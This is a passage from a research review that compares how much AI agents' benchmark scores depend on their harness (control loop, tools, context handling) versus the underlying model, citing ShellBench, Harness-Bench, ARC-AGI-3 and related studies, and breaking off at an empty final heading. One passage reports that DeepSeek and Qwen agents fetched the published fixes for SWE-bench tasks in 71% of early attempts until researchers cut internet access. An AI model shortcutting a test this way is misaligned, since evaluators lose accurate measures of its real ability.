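*HarnessX* (2026) is broader in scope but tests its results less strictly. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, revises the harness in four stages, condensing the records of past attempts, then planning, writing and criticising changes. Fixed rules then determine which changes are accepted. The average gain across 15 combinations of model and benchmark was 14.5 percentage points, but this figure uses the best round of each run, measured on the same tasks used to revise the harness. The developers did not test any unseen tasks. On one benchmark, the four-stage version scored 87.4%, while a version in which a single agent handled each round of revision in one session scored 86.4%, so dividing the work into stages seems to have added little accuracy.

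Repeated revision sometimes made the harness worse. In a customer-service test, the system added another reminder to the harness in each of five successive rounds. The share of tasks passed rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict, and a sixth reminder brought it down to 80.7%. Two rounds later, the system replaced the reminders with a structural change, and the pass rate recovered. On GAIA, a set of varied research questions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 73.8% to 49.5% after 15 rounds of revision to a single harness. Keeping several versions of the harness and sending each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks prevented the decline, though again only on tasks the system had already seen.

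Shah and Kathrotia describe the same danger in other systems. One that revised itself without restrictions got the highest score on the tasks it practised on, but gained almost nothing on different kinds of task and used more than twice as many tokens per task. Another edited every part of its harness at once and did worse on unseen tasks than it had with the original. Small edits and tests on separate tasks reduce the problem, and some revisions carry over. According to the summary of the Meta-Harness project in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a stronger agent revised a harness for competition mathematics, and five models not involved in the revision improved by an average of 4.7 points.

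A self-revising harness also needs a way to detect failures it can't repair. Shah and Kathrotia attribute a failure to the harness if the model identified the right fix but a tool rejected it, or if the loop ended before the tests ran. They advise leaving the harness alone if every tool worked, the information stayed in the context and the model still got the substance wrong on every attempt. By that test, many of the CL-bench answers that misapplied information in the context would reflect limits of the model.

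## How much of an agent's performance comes from the harness

Changing a harness can clearly raise a model's score, but premise 4 also requires the gains to be large compared with those from better models, and to last when better models arrive. To test the first requirement, researchers can change the harness while keeping the model, then change the model while keeping the harness, and compare the effects. Few had done so before 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced a public leaderboard known as HAL, found only two benchmarks in its collection on which four or more of its nine models had been tested in the same harness. HAL's developers made 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks to fill this gap, and other groups followed. The results range from no measurable difference between harnesses to a difference of almost 50 points.

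### Large differences between harnesses

SWE-bench Verified Mini is a set of 50 repairs to real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% of them in SWE-Agent, a harness designed for this kind of work, and 34% in the HAL Generalist Agent, a harness for many kinds of task. With the same change of harness, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite these gaps in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* as evidence that a score belongs to a model and a harness together. HAL's leaderboard for the set, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, gives only one run per entry, but a gap of 34 points is 17 of the 50 repairs, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

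HAL's page on the same model at a high reasoning setting, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, shows a smaller gap on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published scientific results. The model scored 44.4% in a harness made for that benchmark and 28.9% in the Generalist Agent. On GAIA's research questions, it scored 70.9% in the Generalist Agent, so that harness works but seems poorly suited to programming.

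*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses on jobs such as updating business records and preparing reports, with partial credit for finished parts. The current version has 300 tasks and ten models. Other papers quote a spread of 23.8 points between harnesses, which comes from an earlier version with different tasks and models. On the 274 general tasks, the best and worst harness for a given model were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Some gaps were also very wide on the 26 tasks that involve images or other media, where Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and 72.7 in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant.

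The best-known case is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

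| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The main difference between the two harnesses is that the adapter preserves more of the model's reasoning between turns, so Astra could probably work out most of the games but lost part of its reasoning in the Standard harness.

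Zhang and colleagues argue from results like these that the harness often determines performance more than the model does when tasks are long and the models are of comparable ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in one standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the standard harness.

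They also give a structural reason. A model depends on the harness for its context, its memory and any sign that it has made an error. A better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that the response to an error depends on the harness and does not improve with the model. That last claim seems too strong. A harness can return the message from a failed test, but the model still has to work out what went wrong.

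### Reruns as a control

An agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once, so any comparison of two harnesses includes some luck. Most comparisons did not measure how much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured it by rerunning the same model in the same harness, then checked whether switching harnesses changed the results more than rerunning did.

The researchers tested seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, with long instructions, separate tools for reading and editing files, and automatic compaction. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and very little else. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and they separated the 45 that should take a person at least an hour from the other 447. They also cut the agents off from the internet, because in early runs 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek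 and Qwen models had fetched the published fix.

On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most of these changes cancel out, since some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. If a share f of the outcomes on n tasks changes at random, and either direction is equally likely, the typical difference in pass rate is about

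√(f / n)

With f at 13%, this gives 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.7 points for 445, the number of tasks Liu and Han could score in the larger set. A difference must be about twice these values before luck is an unlikely explanation.

A harness with strengths of its own should outperform others on the same tasks each time. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one harness solved a hard task and another failed it in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five of those cases, which is about what chance would produce. When the researchers instead compared the two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases.

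On the larger set, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The data are less precise for individual models, but they rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses.

The two clear exceptions both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a 14-point lead for OpenCode. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. So a harness can matter, but a result from one model or set of tasks may not hold for another.

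The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also show that a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been significant on a standard statistical test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had found something similar on 50 command-line tasks. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses, and each model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. The harnesses did affect how the agents failed. Agents in OpenCode tended to fall idle or run out of time with both models, and agents in another harness tended to run out of turns. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor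 of 40.

These studies used coding tasks that people would mostly finish within hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also tests models on longer tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sceptics suspected that METR's simple harnesses made models look weaker than they are, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those harnesses with commercial ones.

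METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared the results with its earlier tests of Opus 4.5 in a basic ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, where one set of model calls proposes several actions and another rates them. To account for chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

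The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial harnesses, because their makers designed them for use with a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also thought a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might use the harness much better, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double. For Claude Code, raising the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million hardly changed the time horizon, so a shortage of tokens did not explain its result.

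### Main effects and interactions

If a harness helps one model and hurts another, its average effect can be close to zero even though the choice matters for both. Testing many models in the same few harnesses can separate these effects. The largest such test so far is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026. Each model attempted each task three times in each harness at each of three levels of reasoning effort, except that one DeepSeek model did not run in one of the harnesses, for a total of 53,100 attempts. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

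Six of the scores are enough to show the two kinds of effect. Pi is one of the simpler harnesses in the study.

| Model | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For the two OpenAI models, the choice of harness affects the score more than the choice of model. Moving from Pi to Claude Code lowers Astra's score by 9.9 points and Sol's by 9.4, while Astra leads Sol by 2.7 points in Pi and 2.2 in Claude Code. The average differences, called main effects, are about 9.7 points for the harness and 2.5 for the model. Together with the mean of the four scores, they predict each score to within about 0.1 points.

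Now compare Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. The same move from Pi to Claude Code costs Astra 9.9 points but gains Fable 2.0, so no single figure describes what the harness does. The remainder is the interaction. For any pair of model and harness, it equals

interaction = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

For Astra in Pi, that is 65.3 − 60.35 − 63.15 + 61.175, or about 3 points more than expected from the two averages. The better choice between Pi and Claude Code would depend on which of these models the shop's owner uses.

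Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the same idea as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between reruns

Across the 11 models that ran in all five ShellBench harnesses, the model accounted for 95.7% of the total variation in performance, the harness for 0.4% and the interaction between them for 4.0%. Each share is based on the squared effect, summed over all the runs. Koc and colleagues did not separate out the variation between reruns, so the interaction figure includes some luck.

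Average scores show the same pattern, ranging from 18.8% to 62.5% across the 12 models but from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses. Claude Code scored lowest, and the other four harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. OpenClaw came first, and several of the study's researchers help maintain it, but its lead over second place was only 0.01 points.

For a user who has already chosen a model, the harness matters more than the 0.4% suggests. The best and worst harnesses for the same model were a median of 6.2 points apart. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model still made a larger difference, with a median gap of 45.7 points between the best and worst models in the same harness.

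Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached a similar conclusion from a much wider range of tests. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its maker's own harness. After adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, they estimated a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst model on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

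The same group selected 82 particularly hard tasks as a smaller benchmark, Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on it once per harness. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their makers' harnesses, but by smaller margins. Models from other companies ran in both Claude Code and Terminus-2, and did not consistently do better in Claude Code.

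Models can do better in the harness their makers trained them to use, but they don't always. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. On ShellBench, however, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% in Claude Code, which comes from the same company, and 49.3% in two of the other harnesses. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in Codex, Pi and Hermes, another open-source harness.

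### The choice of models decides the answer

The ShellBench models differ greatly in ability, so we would expect the model to account for most of the variation. When Koc and colleagues repeated the calculation for the five best models, the model's share was still 65.6%. The last two rows of this table show the results of applying their method to the published scores of even smaller groups.

| Models compared | Model | Harness | Interaction |
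|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Best five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Best four | 15% | 47% | 39% |
| Best three | 2% | 55% | 43% |

Leaving out one model, Muse Wonder Full, reduces the model's share of the variation from 65.6% to 15%. Among the three best models, whose averages are only 1.1 points apart, the choice of model explains almost none of the variation. Most of the variation in that row comes from the low scores of the two OpenAI models in Claude Code.

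The argument of Zhang and colleagues covers only models of comparable ability. They say that an experiment could refute it by varying both the model and the harness and finding that scores vary more with the model. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a balanced experiment, scores vary more with the model exactly when its main effect explains a larger share of the variance than the harness's does, because the interaction between them adds equally to both. By that test, ShellBench's results refute the argument for its five best models but support it for its four best.

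Selecting models that score alike removes most of the variation that the model could explain, so the argument is close to true by definition. It is useful for reading a leaderboard, where a 2-point lead may come entirely from the harness, but it has little bearing on premise 4, which compares the harness with better models, because better models would score higher. ShellBench may not be a fair test of the argument either, because the argument covers only long tasks and the median ShellBench attempt took between one and three minutes, depending on the harness.

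### Why some gaps are so much larger than others

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. A harness makes the most difference when it is added to a model that had none. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, a coding harness raised GPT-5's score from zero to 94. Neither ShellBench nor Liu and Han's experiments included a model without a harness. Even mini-SWE-agent has a control loop and a command line that lets a model search files, edit them and run tests.

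The instructions and tool descriptions in mini-SWE-agent total about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code, yet the two harnesses solved almost the same number of tasks. For software repairs, a simple loop with a command line therefore seems to account for nearly all of the harness's contribution to the score, with the engineering that distinguishes products adding little. Because mini-SWE-agent doesn't manage its context, 11 of its 45 attempts at the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B ended when the history no longer fitted in the context window. But the other two harnesses also failed most of these tasks.

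Other large gaps appear when one of the harnesses is weak, or unsuited to the model or the job. In Harness-Bench, five of the seven harnesses had overall scores between 65.3 and 66.3, while Goose scored 62.0 and Nanobot 59.7. Without those two, the range of scores for Qwen3.8-27B on the general tasks shrinks from 39.2 points to 6.8. Yao and colleagues also tested how much choosing the best harness for each model improves on using one harness for all. They chose the harnesses using some of the tasks and checked the results on the rest. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, but the share of jobs completed in full showed a small but real gain of 2.5 to 2.7 points.

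A single fault sometimes accounts for most of a gap in scores. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects a harness to a benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. In their own tests, a limit on the length of a single response probably caused OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after cutting off a response, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and all but one of these failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, although the improvement was not statistically significant. These are harness effects under the broad definition of a harness, but they show that a harness can keep a model from using its ability, which is different from adding to that ability.

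Luck widens the gaps further when researchers report only the best and worst of several harnesses. Harness-Bench ran each combination once. If its outcomes vary between runs as often as those on Liu and Han's hard tasks, seven equally good harnesses would produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest scores over 274 tasks. Partial credit probably makes the true figure somewhat smaller. A gap of 5.0 points is then weak evidence that the harnesses differ, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 9.5.

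The harness's effect also depends on the kind of task. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, much more than in ShellBench. One set of tasks involves questions about a patient history too long for a single context window, so the agent has to search the files for the relevant session. Gemma4-26B-A4B answered 49% of these questions correctly in a harness called ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex. On clinical calculations, the same model scored 0.08 and 0.09 out of 1 in those two harnesses. Codex helped the model find evidence but could not make up for its weakness in calculation.

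ARC-AGI-3 also depends heavily on memory, because each move may reveal a rule that the player needs much later. Software repair depends less on memory, because the files hold the current state of the work and the agent can reread them. Terminus-2's lack of built-in tools for images or web pages explains part of its disadvantage in the Harbor-Index results. On ordinary spreadsheet editing, by contrast, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two of their harnesses with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

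Finally, the grading can favour a habit that a harness encourages. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner and name the files it based its choice on. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they did not name their sources properly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues left out the criteria on naming sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. An owner who cares only about the restaurant would rank the harnesses differently from one who wants to check the reasoning.

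### Comparing the gains with those from better models

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare the two kinds of gain. They reviewed published improvements of five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and the generation of new training data. Because each improvement helped on different tasks, they converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in performance.

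Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Under the 2022 scaling law, five times the compute means a model about 2.2 times as large, trained on 2.2 times as much data, and twenty times the compute means about 4.5 times as much of each. By this measure, some of the gains available in 2023 matched those from a substantially larger model.

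The estimates only partly support premise 4. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some of the improvements involved fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and so isn't part of a harness. They estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A gain on one benchmark also may not appear on another. A calculator may improve arithmetic as much as an enormous increase in training compute would, but not help with a question about contract law. Most agents now have tools and a control loop, so developers can't get those gains again by adding them.

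ARC-AGI-3 allows a more recent comparison, provided that the scores come from the same harness. Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 54.9 points more than Sol. Moving Astra to the adapter added another 37.2 points.

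Both gains are large, and the one from the better model is larger. The second figure might have been higher if the scale did not end at 100%. The three scores also do not show how much the adapter would have raised Sol's score, so we cannot tell whether the adapter's effect depends on the model. If Sol could not work out the rules of the games, keeping its reasoning from one turn to the next would have helped it much less than it helped Astra.

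## Whether better models make the harness unnecessary

The weak version of the argument depends on the second half of premise 4, the claim that the gains from a harness last when better models arrive. If each new model made the previous harness redundant, a harness would only let us do sooner what the next model could do without it.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known reason to expect better models to make the harness unnecessary is a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and at first this always helps. Later the program stops improving, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.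 Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay for people who build agents, applies the lesson to harnesses. In one of its examples, a structure that had made up for a weakness in 2024 models held back later ones. The developer Lance Martin had written a program that produces research reports. Models in 2024 could not reliably call tools, so he fixed the order of work in code. One model call divided the request into sections, several workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and a last step joined them. By 2025 models could call tools, and he rebuilt the program with sub-agents but kept the parallel writing. The sub-agents communicated poorly and their sections didn't fit together.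 The reports improved when he moved all the writing to a single final step.

Sutton's argument counts against some parts of a harness more than others. A fixed list of planning steps is the kind of built-in knowledge he warns about, but a loop that lets a model attempt a repair, run the tests and try again is a simple form of search, which he recommends. If he is right, harnesses will become simpler but won't necessarily disappear. The near tie between mini-SWE-agent and the much more elaborate Claude Code on software repairs fits that prediction.

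### How training absorbs a harness

Absorption happens when a model learns to do by itself what a harness used to make it do. In 2022, ReAct needed a prompt with worked examples to get a model to write down its thoughts between actions. Guo and colleagues describe how developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to plan, choose tools and check their results. So a short instruction is often enough now.

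Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tested absorption directly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, the model reads a description of a criminal case and names the charge, out of 215 possibilities. The harness finds similar past cases and asks the model for a draft answer. It then retrieves some cases with the same charge and some with different ones, and asks again. Training has four steps:

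1. The model answers the case without the harness.
2. The harness runs on the same case and collects the draft and the retrieved cases.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads this material and computes, at each token of the answer from step 1, the probability it would give to every possible next token.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that its own probabilities move towards those of the copy.

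Suppose the model gives "theft" a probability of 40% from the description alone, while the copy, which has seen the past cases, gives it 90%. Training then raises the model's 40%. Over thousands of cases, the model learns to produce from the description alone answers that previously required the past cases. The researchers also tried the method on naming types of chemical reaction.

| Set-up | Criminal charges (F1 score) | Reaction types (accuracy, %) |
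|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Original model in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| After training on the harness, no harness | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| After training on the harness, harness put back | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The F1 score, here out of 100, penalises both wrong and missed charges. The trained model did better alone than the original model did in the harness, and putting the harness back made it worse. But not all of the improvement came from absorbing the harness. Training used 10,000 labelled examples for each task, and ordinary reinforcement learning also raised both scores substantially. The harness added about 7 points beyond that on criminal charges and less than 1 on chemical reactions.

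Agents can also absorb written advice through training. *SkillScaffold* (2026) describes a method that gives a model short written skills during reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks where it fails without them. Later in training, the model's success without the skills had risen by 17 to 65 points on four sets of agent tasks, although one of these gains could have been due to chance. The model had trained on these tasks, so some of the improvement may come from practice on them.

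Training inside a harness can also leave a model dependent on it. To prevent this, *Harness Annealing* (2026) proposes weakening the harness in stages during training and explicitly teaching the model to make the decisions the harness used to make.

A model that learns to do a harness's work itself still needs compute for that work. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a model trained to write longer chains of reasoning in modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic with remainders. It matched and eventually beat a model that wrote shorter chains inside a harness with a search procedure and a checker. The trained model did the search through extra reasoning, which still required inference compute.

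### Do harness gains shrink as models improve?

If models are taking over the work of harnesses, the choice of harness should matter less with each generation. Results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, seem to show this. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%.

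The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 33.6% comes from an early version of SWE-agent. Without it, the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the five remaining harnesses are within 4.6 points of one another, about the same as the 4.4 points for Opus. The Opus range also mixes two models, since the 73.2% is from Opus 4 and the higher scores are from Opus 4.5. Including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its own harness would widen that range.

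A fairer test compares the same two harnesses across several models. The survey has scores for three Claude models in both mini-SWE-agent and a later version of SWE-agent with more tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Difference in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
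| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

The fuller harness's advantage in points halves with better models, but those models also leave fewer failures to correct. As a share of those failures, the advantage shrinks much less. These published scores come from different sources, and their settings may not match, so they suggest only a modest decline.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the harness doesn't clearly matter less for later models. GPT-5's scores on the public leaderboard differed by up to 15.7 points between harnesses. The ranges for three later models were 13.7 points (GPT-5.3-Codex), 18.4 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 20.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These ranges aren't strong evidence, though, because developers choose which combinations of model and harness to submit, and a model with more submissions will tend to have a wider range.

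In Harness-Bench, which compared seven harnesses on office-type jobs, Yao and colleagues found that better models' average scores varied less between harnesses (correlation −0.76). But when they counted only jobs completed in full, the best model's success rate still differed by 9 points between harnesses. The average scores include partial credit, which may hide differences that matter to someone who needs a finished job.

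The best-controlled evidence suggests that better models do take over the work of the harness, at least in software repair. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of their 45 hard tasks in every run, whichever of three harnesses it used. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line or going back to a release from a year earlier each changed the result by no more than one task. The scores were about 80%, which left room for improvement, yet a year of work on the harness seems to have added almost nothing.

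In one side experiment, switching off the written reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in Claude Code or OpenCode. The larger harnesses may have supplied some of the structure that the model's reasoning normally provides, and they might do the same for a weaker model. But 11 points is only about five tasks, so the difference could be luck.

Even a simple harness has to suit the model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports tests of a basic ReAct-style agent on four coding and command-line benchmarks. The agent matched or exceeded the models' officially reported scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases. To achieve this, the researchers adapted the tools to each model family, because no single set was best for all of them.

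### When a new model overtakes a harness

On two other benchmarks, a new model quickly overtook an elaborate harness. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Johan Land's harness, built around existing models, led with 72.9%. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

But Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, which takes extra inference compute and resembles a harness running several attempts and comparing them. Google's product was therefore doing some of the work that Land's software had done, and the two scores don't show how much of that work was in the weights. They also don't show what Land's harness would have scored with Deep Think.

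Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar sequence. GPT-6 Astra came after Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents, and scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in June, so the difference between their scores may partly reflect the corrections rather than a better model. Astra's score is also so close to the maximum that it leaves little room to measure whether a harness would still help.

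Both cases support Sutton to the extent that someone who spends months on a harness for one benchmark may soon lose the lead to a company with a better model. They don't show that the better model doesn't benefit from a harness, since Astra itself gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from one that preserved its reasoning.

### Models that depend on their training harness

Training a model inside a harness adapts its weights both to the task and to the harness's conventions, such as its tool names, call format and usual order of work. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured what happens when such a model moves to a different harness. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks an open model solved before and after fine-tuning on records from OpenHands, a popular open-source harness.

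| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After fine-tuning in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The model scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands before fine-tuning, and 29 points lower after. The fine-tuned model still beat the original in all four harnesses, so some of what it had learned carried over. Another model lost all its gains in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls. It scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode, less than half of what its untuned base model scored there.

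Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the dependence to planning. Some harnesses ask for a written plan first, others spread planning over the whole job, and a model learns whichever pattern it trained on. Asking two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by about 2 points in both Claude Code and OpenCode, far less than most of the losses. Training on varied formats did not solve the problem in one model they tested. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning across many harnesses, which made performance more consistent in two harnesses the model had not trained in.

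This dependence makes it harder to tell whether a new harness is any good. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates two quantities:

performance = best performance the harness allows − loss from the model's mismatch with it

In one experiment with small web tasks, researchers changed the harness so that a model could make several clicks in one action. This slightly raised the best possible performance, but it increased the loss from the mismatch between the model and the harness by about ten times as much, so the unchanged model did worse. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than it would have with the same kind of training in the old one, so a comparison using only fixed weights would have favored the worse harness.

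An old harness can also hold back a model that has changed. In *JoMoHa* (2026), researchers alternated between training a model and revising its harness on the household game ALFWorld. In one game, the later model finished in 14 turns on its own but used all 50 turns with an earlier harness, which had failed to register that an object was already clean. Yet training had lowered its overall success rate without a harness from 82.5% to 48.0%, so the model had not simply outgrown the old one.

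Some harness improvements still help after a change of model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness developed entirely with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 73.8%, from 70.0% with a harness that offered only a command line. So the gains can carry over to another company's model, but premise 4 requires them to carry over to a better one.

### A harness written by a stronger model

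A harness might also let a weak model do the work of a stronger one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. A "builder" model received 195 questions with answers and wrote a harness for a weaker "target" model, whose weights never changed. The researchers then tested the harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

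The experiment included 72 runs with different builders and two target models. In the 57 runs with GPT-5.4-mini, average accuracy rose by 0.275, from 0.488 to 0.763, and every run beat the model without a harness. The other 15 runs used Gemini-3.5-flash, whose average accuracy started at 0.761 and rose by only 0.110.

Gemini, the stronger target, had less room for improvement. With the same five builders, the harnesses removed 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 46% of Gemini's, a much smaller difference than the raw gains suggest. But nearly all of Gemini's gain came from one of the four sets of questions, and it did slightly worse with the harnesses on two of the others. The extra rules seem to have made it miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

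On these questions, a harness could substitute for a better model. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.681 in harnesses it wrote for itself without help from a stronger model, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness. A harness designed by people brought both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini to 0.94, eliminating the difference between them.

The gains are limited as evidence because many builders wrote programs that answered questions without consulting the target model at all. For example, if a story says that Anna left the room before someone moved her keys, a simple rule can work out where she thinks they are. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, code and fixed rules answered practically every question, with an accuracy of 0.879. The weak target model contributed almost nothing because the stronger model had already solved the problem in the code and rules it wrote.

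When a stronger model builds the harness, the experiment therefore mostly shows that a harness can transfer ability from one model to another. The shop's owner could save money this way by having an expensive model write rules for sorting invoices and a cheap one apply them. But the method needs similar tasks and examples to study in advance. The gain was smaller on GAIA2, which tests agents on more varied tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that test from 30.0% to 35.6%. A generally intelligent agent must also handle tasks nobody has studied for it, and the transferred rules may not apply to those.

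### What remains for the harness

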